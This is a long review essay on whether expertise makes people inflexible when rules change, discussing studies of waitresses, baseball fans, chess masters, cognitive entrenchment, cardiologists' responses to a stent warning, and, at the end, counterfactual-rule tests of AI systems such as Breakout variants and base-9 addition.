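If long practice can fix people in one way of seeing a task, the effect should appear outside bridge and tax. Between 1995 and 2008, psychologists looked for it in people who serve drinks for a living, in baseball fans and in chess players. The result about serving drinks has not held up. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet concluded from the chess experiments that more expertise makes people more flexible. They also argued that the bridge experiment cannot show that experts are inflexible, because changing the rules of a game creates a new game in which nobody is yet an expert.

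### Waitresses, bartenders and tilted glasses

If a tilted glass of water is held still, the surface of the water stays level with the ground. In the water-level task, which the psychologists Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder described in 1948, a person sees an outline of a tilted glass and draws a line for the surface. Hecht and Proffitt (1995) report in *The Price of Expertise* that up to 40% of adults draw a line more than five degrees off horizontal, usually tilted in the same direction as the glass.

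Hecht and Proffitt suspected that carrying drinks would make this error worse. A waitress with a full glass watches how close the liquid is to the rim, because that determines whether it spills. She has little reason to compare the surface with the floor, as the water-level task requires. People who judge what is level by a tilted frame tend to err in the direction of the tilt.

The researchers tested 120 people in Munich, in six groups of 20. The waitresses and bartenders had at least five years' experience, and the waitresses worked at the Oktoberfest, where they carried up to five one-litre glass mugs in each hand. The comparison groups were housewives and bus drivers of similar education, and two groups of graduate students. Everyone drew the surface of the water in a glass tilted by 50 degrees, and a line within five degrees of horizontal counted as correct.

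| Group | Correct, out of 20 | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Waitresses | 5 | 21.5° |
| Housewives | 6 | 11.5° |
| Bartenders | 8 | 12° |
| Bus drivers | 15 | 1° |
| Female students | 13 | 2.75° |
| Male students | 16 | 2.25° |

Among the waitresses and bartenders, 32.5% were correct, compared with 52.5% of the housewives and bus drivers. Nearly all of this gap comes from the men, as the difference among the women amounts to one person. Hecht and Proffitt believed theirs was the only documented case of performance declining with experience, although the tax study had appeared four years earlier.

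Waitresses who had worked longer tended to make larger errors, with a correlation of .41. Hecht and Proffitt used this to argue that the job itself caused the errors, rather than simply attracting people who were bad at the task. But waitresses with more years in the job are usually older too, and Hecht and Proffitt note that older people tend to do worse on the task, so age could explain part of the correlation.

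Vasta and colleagues (1997), in *Experience and the Water-Level Task Revisited*, repeated the test in North America with more closely matched groups. They compared bartenders, waiters and waitresses with salespeople and clerical workers of the same gender, age and education. The people who served drinks were more accurate on two versions of the task.

Both studies had only about 20 people in each group, so either result could have been luck. For *A Replication Examining Occupational Experience and Performance on the Water-Level Task*, Tenney, Rochford and colleagues (2026) published their analysis plan and then returned to the Oktoberfest with a much larger sample. They compared 200 servers and bartenders with 170 students and bus drivers. The average error was 9.2 degrees for the experienced group and 9.5 for the others. The experienced group gave slightly more correct answers (59% compared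 with 51%), but chance could easily produce a difference of that size. If experience did as much harm as the 1995 figures suggested, this sample would have had a better than 99% chance of detecting it.

The comparison group was not ideal, because the researchers could recruit few bus drivers and 153 of the 170 were students. But students had done very well in 1995, so comparing servers with them should, if anything, have made the servers look worse. Tenney and colleagues also noticed that the servers seemed to care more about getting the heavy mugs to the table quickly than about avoiding spills, which casts doubt on the original explanation as well as the result. The researchers point out that later papers often cite the 1995 finding without mentioning that Vasta and colleagues found the opposite.

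Even a solid result would have been weak evidence about changed rules, because the water in the drawing behaved normally and the waitresses' job had not changed. Hecht and Proffitt had asked them a question that their job never required them to answer.

### Baseball fans and word puzzles

Wiley used word puzzles to test whether knowledge itself can produce a mental set. In each puzzle, the solver sees three words and must find a fourth that forms a familiar phrase with each. For BLUE, KNIFE and COTTAGE, the answer is "cheese".

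Some of her puzzles began with a word that has a meaning in baseball. One was PLATE, BROKEN, SHOT. A baseball fan is likely to think of home plate, where the batter stands. "Home" also fits BROKEN, as in "broken home", but it doesn't fit SHOT. The answer is "glass". In another version, the third word was REST and "home" was correct. The words appeared one at a time, so a fan had about twelve seconds to settle on "home" before SHOT ruled it out.

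Wiley's 1998 article reports three experiments of this kind. The figures here come from *Negative Effects of Domain Knowledge on Creative Problem Solving* (Wiley, 1997), a conference paper that describes two experiments from the same dissertation. In the first experiment, 24 students solved the puzzles and then took a 45-question test on baseball. Wiley compared the 12 who scored at least 15 with the 12 who scored lower.

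| Type of puzzle | Solved by students who knew less baseball | Solved by students who knew more |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to baseball | 50% | 50% |
| Baseball suggests the right answer | 40% | 38% |
| Baseball suggests a wrong answer | 40% | 15% |

The two groups did equally well on the unrelated puzzles, so the fans were not worse at puzzles in general. On the misleading ones, they did much worse than the students who knew less, which is a reversal. Oddly, the fans' knowledge didn't help them when "home" was the answer, as it should have if it brought the word to mind so forcefully. But each student solved only five puzzles of that type, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

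In the second experiment, half of the 40 volunteers began with a memory exercise that contained the misleading answers. Among those who skipped the exercise, the fans again scored lower than the less knowledgeable group on the misleading puzzles (27% compared with 46%). The exercise lowered the less knowledgeable group's score to 32%, but the fans who did it scored 36%, no worse than the fans who skipped it. Wiley interprets this to mean that the fans' own knowledge had already brought the wrong answers to mind, so seeing them beforehand made no difference.

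Everyone then tried the puzzles again, either immediately or after about ten minutes of other tasks. The less knowledgeable group improved more after a break, while the fans improved more without one. Wiley suggests that a wrong idea from a memory exercise fades with time, whereas a fan's knowledge brings the wrong idea back whenever the word PLATE appears. The detailed figures don't fit this explanation very well. Among fans who had skipped the memory exercise, a break made almost no difference to their improvement on the misleading puzzles. The large difference was on puzzles unrelated to baseball, where fans who retried immediately solved 56% of the ones they had missed, compared with 21% for those who took a break. Each of these groups had about five people, so the effect of the break may well be due to chance.

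The basic result is more secure, since it appeared in both experiments. Unlike Luchins's participants, the fans had built up their knowledge over years, but they were hardly experts. Fans needed only a third of the marks on the baseball test to count as knowledgeable, and the best score in the first experiment was 32 out of 45. As with the waitresses, no rule had changed, so the fans' knowledge was still correct, but the puzzles were not about baseball.

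### A familiar checkmate and a shorter one

Chess gave psychologists a way to test real experts in their own field. In 1990 Pertti Saariluoma adapted Luchins's design for chess players. According to Bilalić and colleagues, he gave 12 players several positions that they could win with the same well-known checkmate, followed by a position that also allowed two shorter wins. Ten of the 12 missed both shorter wins.

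In another of his experiments, six players saw positions with a familiar solution and a better one, and only 11% of their answers were the better one. Six others saw nearly the same positions, but with one piece moved so that the familiar solution no longer worked, and they succeeded 69% of the time. The better solution was evidently not too hard to find when the familiar one was unavailable. Most of Saariluoma's players were fairly weak by expert standards, though, and his one grandmaster had noticed the alternatives at once. Bilalić and colleagues wanted to know whether stronger players resist mental set better.

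They recruited 34 experts from chess clubs and a team championship: six grandmasters, six international masters, 11 masters and 11 candidate masters. The average Elo rating is 1500, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 200 points. Even the candidate masters averaged about 2130, about three standard deviations above the mean.

Each expert saw a position that White could win in five moves by a "smothered mate". In this sequence, White sacrifices the queen to force a black piece onto the king's only escape square, and then a knight gives checkmate. Young players learn it early because it is elegant and easy to remember. The position also allowed a less familiar checkmate in three moves. The experts had unlimited time to find the shortest win and thought aloud as they searched.

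Players who missed the shorter win then saw a second, almost identical position. One black bishop stood on a different square, which made the smothered mate impossible and left only the win in three moves. Three groups of eight weaker players tried only this second position.

| Players | Standard deviations above average | Found the shorter win with the familiar one present | Found it with the familiar one removed |
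|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 5.5 | 100% | Not needed |
| International masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | – | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | – | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | – | 0% |

The second position makes the experiment convincing. Every expert who had missed the shorter win found it once the smothered mate was gone, so they had been capable of finding it. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet report evidence that this success did not come from having already studied a similar board. Comparable experts who saw only the second position solved it in 37 seconds, while those who had first tried the other position took 78. The earlier attempt had slowed them down, which is negative transfer in the strict sense.

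Laziness doesn't explain the failures either. Every player noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter solution. Those who failed kept looking for eight or nine seconds, about as long as the successful players needed. Recordings of another group's eye movements show why the search failed: the players said they were looking for an alternative, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the smothered mate.

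Other strong players did not expect this. Bilalić and colleagues showed both solutions to 12 experts and asked them to guess what share of players at each level would find the shorter one. The experts guessed that 59% of candidate masters would find it, but none did.

### A loss of three standard deviations

To measure the effect of the distraction, Bilalić and colleagues asked how much weaker a player would have to be to do equally badly without it. International masters who saw the familiar solution succeeded about as often as Class A players who didn't see it (50% and 63%). In the same comparison, masters did about as well as Class B players (18% and 13%), and candidate masters did as well as Class C players (0% and 0%). The two groups in each pair are three standard deviations apart in skill.

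That is a gap of 600 rating points, at which the stronger player should score about 97% against the weaker one. But it describes one decision in one kind of position, and doesn't mean that a master who misses a quicker checkmate will play the rest of the game like a Class B player.

The estimate is also rough. The international masters' 50% is three players out of six, and the Class B players' 13% is one out of eight. The grandmasters showed no loss, but the size of the candidate masters' loss is uncertain. Both groups in the last pair scored zero, so the loss could be three standard deviations or more.

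Bilalić and colleagues also tried the first position on some players weaker than candidate masters, and all of them failed. Class A players' success rate therefore seems to fall from 63% to zero when the familiar solution is present, while Class C players fail either way. The biggest losses were among mid-level players, who were good enough to find the shorter win but not when the familiar solution distracted them. Comparing only candidate masters with Class C players would suggest that the familiar solution hurts experts far more, by 100 percentage points to zero, whereas comparing candidate masters with grandmasters would suggest that expertise protects people. Frensch and Sternberg compared two levels of bridge skill, and their result might have been different with another two.

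### Less famous patterns and harder plans

The smothered mate is unusually memorable, and players rarely have to look for the shortest of several wins. In a second experiment, Bilalić and colleagues gave 36 other experts five minutes to find the best move in each of five positions. In most of the positions, a familiar move gained an advantage, but a less obvious one gained more.

On the four harder positions, the grandmasters and international masters found the best move 92% of the time, masters 69% and candidate masters 35%. Class A, B and C players, working on versions without the familiar solution, scored 91%, 66% and 47%. The familiar solution again lowered the experts' performance by about three standard deviations. In the fifth and easiest position, every expert found the best move even though the familiar one was available. Familiar solutions seem to keep experts from finding better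 ones mainly when the better ones are hard to see.

The strongest players did well partly because some of the supposedly unfamiliar moves were familiar to them. The top group saw the best move immediately in half of the cases, compared with 9% for the candidate masters. But skill still mattered when players did not see the move immediately. On three of the four harder positions, the top group eventually found it in 11 of 12 such cases, the masters in 13 of 24 and the candidate masters in 11 of 32. On the fourth, nobody saw the best move immediately, and the players who eventually found it had higher ratings than those who did not.

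In the remaining position, the familiar move lost the game by force, rather than being merely second best. This position is more like a deep change than the others, since a move that usually works has become a mistake. Of the candidate masters, 13% found the right move, compared with 75% of the top group.

*The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) reports a more reassuring experiment with 17 experts and 17 unrated club players. When the familiar move was good but not the best, eight people in each group chose it. In three other positions the familiar move was a blunder, and no experts and only a minority of novices chose it. Experts can evidently reject a tempting move when it fails badly enough for them to notice. How easily they notice probably varies by position, which may be why the candidate masters did so poorly in the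 earlier study.

The third experiment of 2008 concerned longer-term plans. Its 12 players all specialised in the same opening, so they shared much of the relevant knowledge. In the first position, a standard pawn advance was the right plan. In the second, a bishop stood on a different square and the advance was a mistake. In the third, the bishop stayed on that square but a knight had also moved, which made the advance correct again.

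All 12 solved the first two positions. Only four solved the third, and all four were grandmasters. Most of the others considered the pawn advance but dismissed it. They had learned an exception to the plan and kept applying it when the reason for it no longer held. Bilalić and colleagues concede that the grandmasters may not have been more flexible in any way separate from their knowledge. The grandmasters judged the alternatives more accurately, saw that none was satisfactory and so had a reason to reconsider the plan.

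Bilalić and colleagues conclude from the three experiments that the remedy for inflexibility is more expertise. This is a reasonable reading of the chess results, but some players may have become grandmasters partly because they were already flexible.

Chess may also give people more practice in being flexible than most work does. Bilalić and colleagues acknowledge that chess players constantly meet new positions and so get plenty of practice adapting what they know. They reply that skilled typists can stop within a couple of keystrokes of noticing an error, and that table tennis players adjust the bat in the last 150 milliseconds of the ball's flight. These examples show that people keep some control over automatic skills, but stopping an error is easier than adopting a new rule. Kershaw's fast typists still tended to hit the old keys even though they knew that some letters had moved.

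### Is a changed game a new game?

Bilalić and colleagues also set the earlier studies aside for a more basic reason. They argue that Frensch and Sternberg created a new game when they changed the rules of bridge, and that neither the experts nor the novices had ever practised it. Likewise, a waitress is an expert at serving drinks, not at drawing water levels, and a baseball fan has no special skill at word puzzles. If a tennis champion struggles at squash, we don't conclude that tennis makes people rigid. On this view, researchers can show that experts are inflexible only by finding inflexibility in the activity they have mastered.

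This seems right about the waitresses and the baseball fans but less convincing about bridge. The experts still beat the novices at the modified game, so much of their expertise must have carried over. Whether a game is new is also a matter of degree. Bridge with stars and moons for suits is still bridge, while poker is a different game even with the same cards. Bridge with a new rule about who leads is somewhere in between, but much closer to bridge.

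The objection is also too broad. Bilalić and colleagues describe two kinds of inflexibility. In one, people miss a better solution because they already have one that works. In the other, the task changes and experts cannot suppress their old procedures long enough to develop new ones. If every changed task counts as a new field, no experiment could reveal the second kind, however badly the experts did.

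The best reply comes from working life, where people keep the same jobs when the rules change. After a legislature rewrites part of the tax code, an accountant's clients go on relying on skill built up under the old law. There may be no experts in the new law yet, but the clients still have to decide whose advice to trust, and the accountant they rely on has kept the habits formed under the old one.

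Bilalić and colleagues themselves cite the psychologist James Reason, who showed that experienced operators, such as controllers in nuclear power stations, have caused many accidents by sticking to well-practised routines after a malfunction had made those routines wrong. A faulty reactor responds differently from a working one, much as a game does after a rule change. But nobody would excuse the controllers by saying that a faulty reactor is a new machine in which they had no expertise, because dealing with faults was part of their job.

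This reply shows that the question matters, whatever we call the changed task, but not that a novice would do better than an expert. An accountant's clients would have reason to switch to a trainee only if the trainee outperformed the accountant after the change, and the bridge experts never fell below the novices on average. The danger is greatest when the change is hard to notice or leaves no time for practice, as in a control room.

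The chess experiments are therefore good evidence, at least for the very best players, against one claim people have drawn from the bridge result, that expertise makes people rigid within their own field. They bear only indirectly on the narrower claim that a deep change can hurt experts more than novices, because the players never faced a new rule. Bilalić and colleagues tested whether a good solution hides a better one. The smothered mate still won the game, though two moves later than necessary, whereas a deep change can turn a good solution into a bad one.

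The experience that protected the grandmasters might not protect them when a rule changes. Bilalić and colleagues attribute the grandmasters' success largely to memory. The grandmasters had met the rarer pattern more often than weaker players had, so it came to mind in the few seconds they spent looking. No player has stored patterns for a rule that has just been introduced. Strong players also check a tempting move by working out what would follow from it, but they do this with the rules they have always used. If knights moved differently, a grandmaster who briefly forgot this could get both the first idea and the check wrong. One who remembered it might work out its consequences far better than an average player could.

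A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could change how the knight moves so that the smothered mate no longer works, tell grandmasters, candidate masters and average club players about the change, and give them a position in which some other move wins. All three groups would know the old pattern. If the grandmasters proposed the smothered mate most often, their skill would be hurting their play. If they proposed it least often, the resistance they showed in 2008 would extend to changed rules.

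## Cognitive entrenchment and the conditions for flexibility, from 2010

The bridge and tax experiments suggest that experts can have trouble with new rules, yet the chess grandmasters found solutions that weaker players missed. Dane's 2010 theory, published in the *Academy of Management Review*, allows for both. He argued that expertise tends to make people less flexible, but that they can avoid this under the right conditions. His article interprets earlier studies and reports no new experiment.

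### How expertise could lead to rigidity

Dane's argument starts from schemas. Experts' schemas contain more than novices' do and link their parts more closely. Experts also use them constantly, and *A Case for Cognitive Entrenchment* (Phan and Ngu, 2021) quotes Dane's suggestion that this frequent use helps make the schemas stable. He calls a high level of stability in a person's domain schemas "cognitive entrenchment."

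A large, closely linked schema might be hard to revise because experts have more to rethink, which is the reason Sternberg gave in the case of bridge. If the rule about who leads changes, a beginner has to replace one fact, but an expert also has to rework every plan that depended on it.

Dane expected stable schemas to limit problem solving, adaptation and the creation of new ideas. An entrenched tax accountant, for example, might treat an unusual case as a routine one or keep claiming a deduction after the law abolished it. The accountant might also never think of a different way to organise a client's affairs.

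Only part of Dane's account rests on experiments. He cited the bridge and tax studies as evidence that experts have difficulty with new rules, and other research as evidence that they struggle to understand how novices approach a problem. He himself proposed that stable schemas explain these difficulties. The summaries of the bridge experiment mention no measure of schemas, and Marchant and colleagues attributed the tax result to a proceduralised rule. Such a rule differs from a stable schema because an accountant could understand a new law perfectly and still enter the old deduction out of habit.

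### When Dane expects experts to stay flexible

According to Dane, entrenchment depends on an expert's task environment and focus of attention as well as on expertise. In a changing environment, experts have to keep revising their schemas, so the schemas become less fixed. Experts who also pay attention to matters outside their domain should be less entrenched too, presumably because they encounter ideas outside their usual schemas.

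Popular accounts, including Grant's, often leave out these conditions. A firm that knew only his version might stop trusting its senior staff with anything new, whereas reading Dane might lead it to give them more varied work.

Tax is an awkward example for the theory because legislatures often amend tax law and courts keep reinterpreting it. Such a changing environment should have kept the experienced practitioners flexible, according to Dane's first condition. One possible reply is that the rules for ordinary business deductions had stayed much the same while other parts of the law changed. That seems reasonable, but researchers would then have to specify which part of an expert's environment varies before testing the prediction. Otherwise they could explain any result afterwards by calling the environment stable or changing.

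The proposal about attention has a similar difficulty. An accountant who studies architecture in the evenings may be more flexible because of the architecture, or may have taken it up because they were already flexible and curious. Outside interests also take time from practice, so such accountants may simply be less expert.

### Routine and adaptive experts

The Japanese psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki had already described two kinds of expert in 1986. Routine experts carry out familiar procedures quickly and accurately. Adaptive experts also understand why the procedures work, so they can change them or invent new ones. Hatano and Inagaki thought people were more likely to develop adaptive expertise if their tasks varied unpredictably and they could experiment without losing a reward.

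Grotzer, Forshaw and Gonzalez, in *Developing Adaptive Expertise for Navigating New Terrain*, give the example of Malik, who has spent ten years casting metal machine parts. He loses his job and joins a firm that makes similar parts by a computer-controlled process. He has to let go of his casting routines, which are now useless, but he can still use his knowledge of how a metal's composition affects its strength. Someone who had learned only the routines would have much less to build on.

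Expertise can carry over to unfamiliar material. The National Research Council's *How People Learn* (2000) describes a study in which historians and high-achieving school students took a test of facts about the American Revolution. Historians who specialised in other periods or regions knew only a third of the answers, and several students outscored several historians. Everyone then had to make sense of conflicting historical documents. The specialists in Asia and the Middle Ages interpreted them in as much depth as the specialists in America, while most of the students had no systematic way to handle the contradictions. The study didn't test a deep change, because the rules of historical reasoning stayed the same.

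Some later writers define adaptive expertise more broadly. Grotzer and colleagues, for example, define it mainly as the ability to gain expertise in new domains. That ability may be useful to teach, but this definition is harder to compare with Dane's idea, because a person could be good at learning new subjects and still be rigid in their own.

Dane's theory and Hatano and Inagaki's older distinction often lead to the same prediction. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally good at a card game. Ana has always played by one set of rules, while Ben's club has changed a rule every few months. Both now face a rule that is new to them. On Dane's theory, Ben should adapt better because he has had to keep revising his schema. Hatano and Inagaki would probably expect the same for a different reason, which is that the changes gave Ben reasons to ask why his strategies worked. If he just memorised a separate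 routine for each version, he would still be a routine expert, and the new rule might trouble him as much as it troubles Ana.

The predictions differ more if a coach explains to some players why each strategy works and drills the rest without explanation. Neither Dane nor Hatano and Inagaki described this experiment, so the entries below extend their ideas to it.

| Training | Loss under a new rule, if stable schemas are the problem | Loss under a new rule, if lack of understanding is the problem |
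|---|---|---|
| One set of rules, drill only | Large | Large |
| One set of rules, with explanations | Large | Small |
| Varied rules, drill only | Small | Large, unless the new rule resembles an earlier one |
| Varied rules, with explanations | Small | Small |

The second row is the most informative. Under Dane's theory, explanations might even increase entrenchment, because they add links between the parts of a schema, but under the other view they are what makes an expert flexible.

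Making the players equally skilled would be difficult. Ben has divided his practice among several versions of the game, so he would need more practice in total to match Ana at the standard version. If he then coped better with the new rule, the extra practice might be the reason. Researchers could instead give both players the same amount of practice, but then Ana would probably start ahead and have more to lose.

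### A card game with a new target

In *When Reflection Hurts*, Alves, Vastola and colleagues (2023) tested how people adapt when a rule change makes their routines obsolete. They recruited 160 MBA students who had led a group at work and had them play a card game in pairs. Six cards lay on a board or in the players' hands, and some were face down. The partners took turns exchanging cards until the red two reached a target position. They could not talk, and each had a different restriction on when they could exchange a card with the target.

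After up to 40 deals, the researchers made the black two the new target and swapped the partners' restrictions. This was a deep change because players could not solve a deal by repeating their old moves. The pairs then played up to 40 more deals. They earned a dollar for each deal they completed, minus ten cents for every move.

Just before the second round, the researchers used a writing task to encourage either intuition or careful reasoning. Half of the pairs wrote about a time when intuition had served them well or careful reasoning had let them down. The other half wrote about a time when careful reasoning had served them well or intuition had let them down. The pairs encouraged to rely on intuition did better, earning an average of $28.35 in the second round, compared with $26.82 for the others. If old habits were the main obstacle, we might have expected the reverse, since careful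 reasoning should help people overcome them.

That difference is under 6%, but the pairs' earnings varied so little that the writing task explained about 41% of the variation that the other experimental factors did not. The advantage was $2.43 among pairs who received little feedback, but only about 60 cents among pairs whose screens showed how far they were from the best solution.

Both groups got worse by about the same amount right after the change. The intuitive pairs then improved faster and settled into new routines sooner. They also relied slightly less on a habitual sequence of moves that was often inefficient, using it 12.6 times on average, compared with 13.4 for the other group. Alves and colleagues suggest that reflection can make old responses more prominent. This resembles the explanation for the tax study, in which examining a case more closely seems to have reminded experienced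 practitioners of their usual rule.

The experiment doesn't show that experience made adapting harder. It had no group that played only the second game, and the pairs earned more after the change than the average of about $23.50 they earned before it. Their general experience of the game probably helped more than their old routines hurt. The researchers also didn't measure how stable anyone's schemas were, and half an hour of practice is very different from a career. The large effect of one short writing task is also surprising. A pilot study with 96 graduate students gave similar results, but other researchers would need to repeat the experiment before managers relied on it.

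### Cardiologists and a safety warning

A safety warning to heart doctors let researchers study people with far more experience. Cardiologists often treat a blocked artery by inserting a stent, a small mesh tube that holds the artery open. Arteries sometimes narrow again around a bare-metal stent, so manufacturers developed drug-eluting stents, which release a drug to prevent this. American regulators approved drug-eluting stents in 2003, and these soon took as much as 90% of the market.

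In 2006, after reports of harm, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed the new stents. It found that they carried greater risks when doctors used them "off-label", for conditions it hadn't approved them to treat, which were often more complicated. The FDA recommended, but didn't require, that doctors use fewer of them. Within a few months, the new stents' market share fell to about 60%.

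Staats, Kc and Gino (2018), in *Maintaining Beliefs in the Face of Negative News*, used records of about 147,000 procedures by 399 cardiologists in Pennsylvania to study how experience affected doctors' reactions to the warning about drug-eluting stents. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Resisting change in the face of negative news?* reports that each additional standard deviation of experience made a doctor 6.3% more likely to choose a drug-eluting stent before the warning and 2.8% more likely after it. It also reports that, after the warning, a doctor's odds of using these stents rose by 2.6% with each standard deviation of experience among the other cardiologists at the same hospital.

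The researchers concluded that experienced doctors were more likely to persist, but the two main figures are weak evidence for this. Experienced doctors already favoured the new stents before the warning, and by a larger margin than after it. Suppose an average doctor went from using them in 90 of every 100 procedures to 60. If the percentages are proportional increases, a doctor with one standard deviation more experience went from about 96 to 62, which is a bigger cut. If they are increases in the odds, the more experienced doctor went from about 90.5 to 60.7, almost the same cut as the average doctor. Staats and colleagues also report that experience led doctors to discount the warning more quickly as time passed, which is better evidence of resistance than their higher use of the stents after the warning.

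Specialists have given conflicting accounts of what the study found. In *Information Shocks and Provider Responsiveness*, Avdic, von Hinke and colleagues (2019) wrote that the more experienced American doctors had responded faster. In the published version of the same research, *Do responses to news matter?* (2024), they wrote that these doctors had responded more slowly, which agrees with Staats and colleagues' conclusion.

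The study tested how doctors react to bad news, not to a changed rule. The evidence about when the new kind of stent was safe changed, but arteries and stents behaved the same way before and after the announcement, and doctors inserted both kinds by the same method. The study also had no novices, since even its least experienced doctors were trained cardiologists.

Two laboratory experiments in the same article tested whether feeling like an expert is enough to make people persist. Scientific American's *Why Too Much Experience Can Backfire* describes what appears to be one of them. Working adults chose between two hypothetical investments, then took a general-knowledge quiz. Some got easy questions, such as which country Toronto is in, and others got hard ones. All of them then learned that their investment had done badly. Those who had taken the easy quiz were less willing to switch. An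 easy general-knowledge quiz doesn't make anyone's schema of investing more stable, so this result would support an explanation based on confidence rather than Dane's theory.

These two experiments warrant caution. After Gino faced allegations of falsifying data in other papers, which she denied, her collaborators disclosed on their website, Many Co-Authors, who had handled the data in their joint work. Staats and Kc state there that Gino collected the data for both laboratory experiments and that they never had the raw data. Staats adds that Gino had no part in collecting or analysing the hospital data.

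Another study of stents distinguished between kinds of expertise that Staats and colleagues had not separated. *The Role of Individual and Organizational Expertise* (Greenwood, Agarwal and colleagues, 2019) used data from Florida to examine how doctors responded to a 2006 guideline that advised using fewer stents of any kind in patients with mild, stable heart disease. Doctors with specialised expertise from deliberate practice adopted it significantly faster than those whose expertise consisted of long tenure or an elite education. The specialised doctors also seem to have influenced their colleagues, since new practices spread within the hospitals where they worked.

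This fits Davis and Solomon's warning against treating years in a job as a measure of skill. If long service slows adaptation while specialised practice speeds it up, anyone who counts only years could wrongly attribute the effect of seniority to expertise. But other differences between the doctors could also explain the result, and Maryland Smith's *Speediness Isn't The Same For All Physicians* (2018) notes that the researchers themselves advised caution for this reason.

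### Other reasons experts adapt slowly

An expert may be slow to change because the change is a bad idea. Swedish data on the same drug-eluting stents provide the best evidence for this. Avdic and colleagues followed 121 cardiologists from 2002 to 2011, measured how quickly each adopted the new stents after the initial good news, and compared the slowest quarter with the rest.

Patients of the slow doctors had fewer heart attacks. The slow doctors were also better at choosing which patients should get the new stents, using doctors' choices after national guidelines appeared in late 2007 as the standard. Their average error was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.43 for the others. They gave the stents less often to patients for whom the guidelines advised against them. A researcher who measured flexibility by speed would have classed the slow doctors as rigid.

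The slow doctors may have known more. About 59% of them worked in teaching hospitals, compared with 11% of the others, and they may have had access to information that was not yet public. But better choices explained only part of their patients' advantage, and the slow group had just 29 doctors. The study also measured reactions to good news. It doesn't show that doctors who ignored the later warning were right, although further reviews confirmed that the new stents were better for certain patients.

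Sweden also helps test two other explanations, money and age. American doctors can have financial reasons to prefer one treatment, whereas Swedish hospital doctors receive a salary and cannot choose their patients. The Swedish doctors still varied greatly in how fast they adopted the new stents, so financial incentives cannot be the whole explanation. The slow doctors averaged 48 years old, almost the same as the others, and Avdic and colleagues found no evidence that experience predicted speed. This counts against the idea that older or more experienced doctors are slow to change in general, though they could still be slow to give up a method they have already adopted.

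Reputation may also matter. A senior accountant who tries a new method risks looking like a beginner in front of clients, while a trainee has little reputation to lose. Trinh proposes that pressure to perform affects how flexible experts are, and that humility and a desire to learn can change this effect, but her sample was small.

Criticism can also make experts more confident when it should make them less so. Rutgers' *Expertise as a Liability?* describes six studies, including one of chief financial officers' stock market forecasts and another of baseball umpires' calls. Experts were more likely than novices to make overconfident predictions after learning that they had been wrong. Training may help with such problems. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues tested most of the national risk analysts in one European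 country and found that training reduced their tendency to favour evidence for what they already believed.

Phan and Ngu argue that sticking with a familiar method can be sensible because it saves time and mental effort. In *A Perceived Zone of Certainty and Uncertainty* (2021), they attribute reluctance to change mainly to a desire for comfort, not to stable schemas. Their main example is the football manager José Mourinho, who won more than 25 trophies before commentators began to say that the game had moved on without him. We cannot tell from his results alone whether he was entrenched, comfortable or unlucky, or whether his rivals had improved.

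Researchers sometimes apply Dane's term in the same way, after seeing experts do badly. European CEO's *Why expertise can lead to bad decision-making* reports a 2016 study in which companies with many experts on their boards were less likely to succeed. John Almandoz, who worked on the study, said that cognitive entrenchment could explain the finding, but several of the other explanations here could too.

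To separate them, researchers could change a rule of bridge, confirm that the change hurts experts more than novices, and then give different groups of experts different kinds of help.

| Possible reason for slow adaptation | Help that should reduce the experts' loss |
|---|---|
| Incentives | Paying them for good results under the new rule |
| Status | Keeping their results private |
| Distrust | Letting them check that the new rule is really in force |
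| Habit | Giving them more time for each decision |
| Stable schemas | Working through what else changes as a result of the new rule |

Researchers can't assign age at random, so they could instead compare experts and novices of the same age, including people who took up bridge late in life.

Researchers would also need to measure schemas directly. Otherwise, their only evidence of entrenchment would be the inflexibility it is meant to explain. They could ask players, before and after the rule change, how closely pairs of ideas are related. Under the old rule, the winner of a trick chooses the next suit, so winning and choosing the suit are closely related. That connection is gone if the player of the lowest card now leads. An entrenched expert might be able to recite the new rule but still rate the two ideas as closely related.

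If Dane's theory is right, the experts whose ratings changed least should make the most mistakes, even when they have money at stake, privacy and plenty of time. If the ratings change at once but the mistakes continue whenever players have to hurry, habit is the better explanation, and the players probably need practice with the new rule more than they need to have it explained again.

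## Changed rules given to AI systems, from 2017

Researchers can run a cleaner version of the bridge experiment on an AI system than on people, because they can give the same system the ordinary task and the altered one in separate sessions, so that nothing it did in the first affects the second. Many of these tests use counterfactual tasks, which are familiar tasks with one rule changed. A system that follows the new rule should do about as well as usual, while one that still follows the old rule will give answers that are correct only under that rule.

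The bridge experts lost more than the novices did, so a fall in one AI system's score isn't enough to match that result. The nearest thing to a novice is a weaker system of the same kind. Most of the tests involve language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers often build the same model in several sizes, and the larger ones usually do better at ordinary tasks. We can therefore treat the larger models as experts and the smaller ones as novices, and ask which a changed rule hurts more. The comparison is loose, since even a small model has trained on more text than a person could read, which makes it more like a weak player than a true beginner.

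### Breakout and base 9

In the video game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky and colleagues (2017) trained a system on the ordinary game with A3C, a leading learning method of the time, and then tested it on altered versions without further training. In one version, the paddle was a few pixels higher. This is a surface change, since getting the paddle under the ball still works. The A3C system averaged 1 point or 11, depending on how much information it received about the objects on the screen. The researchers' own program, which learned rules of cause and effect and used them to plan, averaged 41, compared with 36 on the ordinary game.

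Another version had a wall in the middle of the screen, so the player had to aim around it. This is closer to a deep change, because some shots that used to work no longer did. The A3C system averaged 8 to 10 points and the planning program averaged 35. But the paper doesn't give the A3C system's score on the ordinary game, so we can't tell how much skill the system lost.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested four language models on eleven kinds of task, each under the usual rules and under altered ones. One was addition in base 9, where a column carries over at nine instead of ten. To add 27 and 35 in base 9, we start with 7 + 5, which is twelve, or one nine and three left over. We write 3 and carry 1, and the answer is 63, whereas the usual method gives 62. This is a deep change, because the practised way of carrying now gives wrong answers even though the numbers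 look ordinary.

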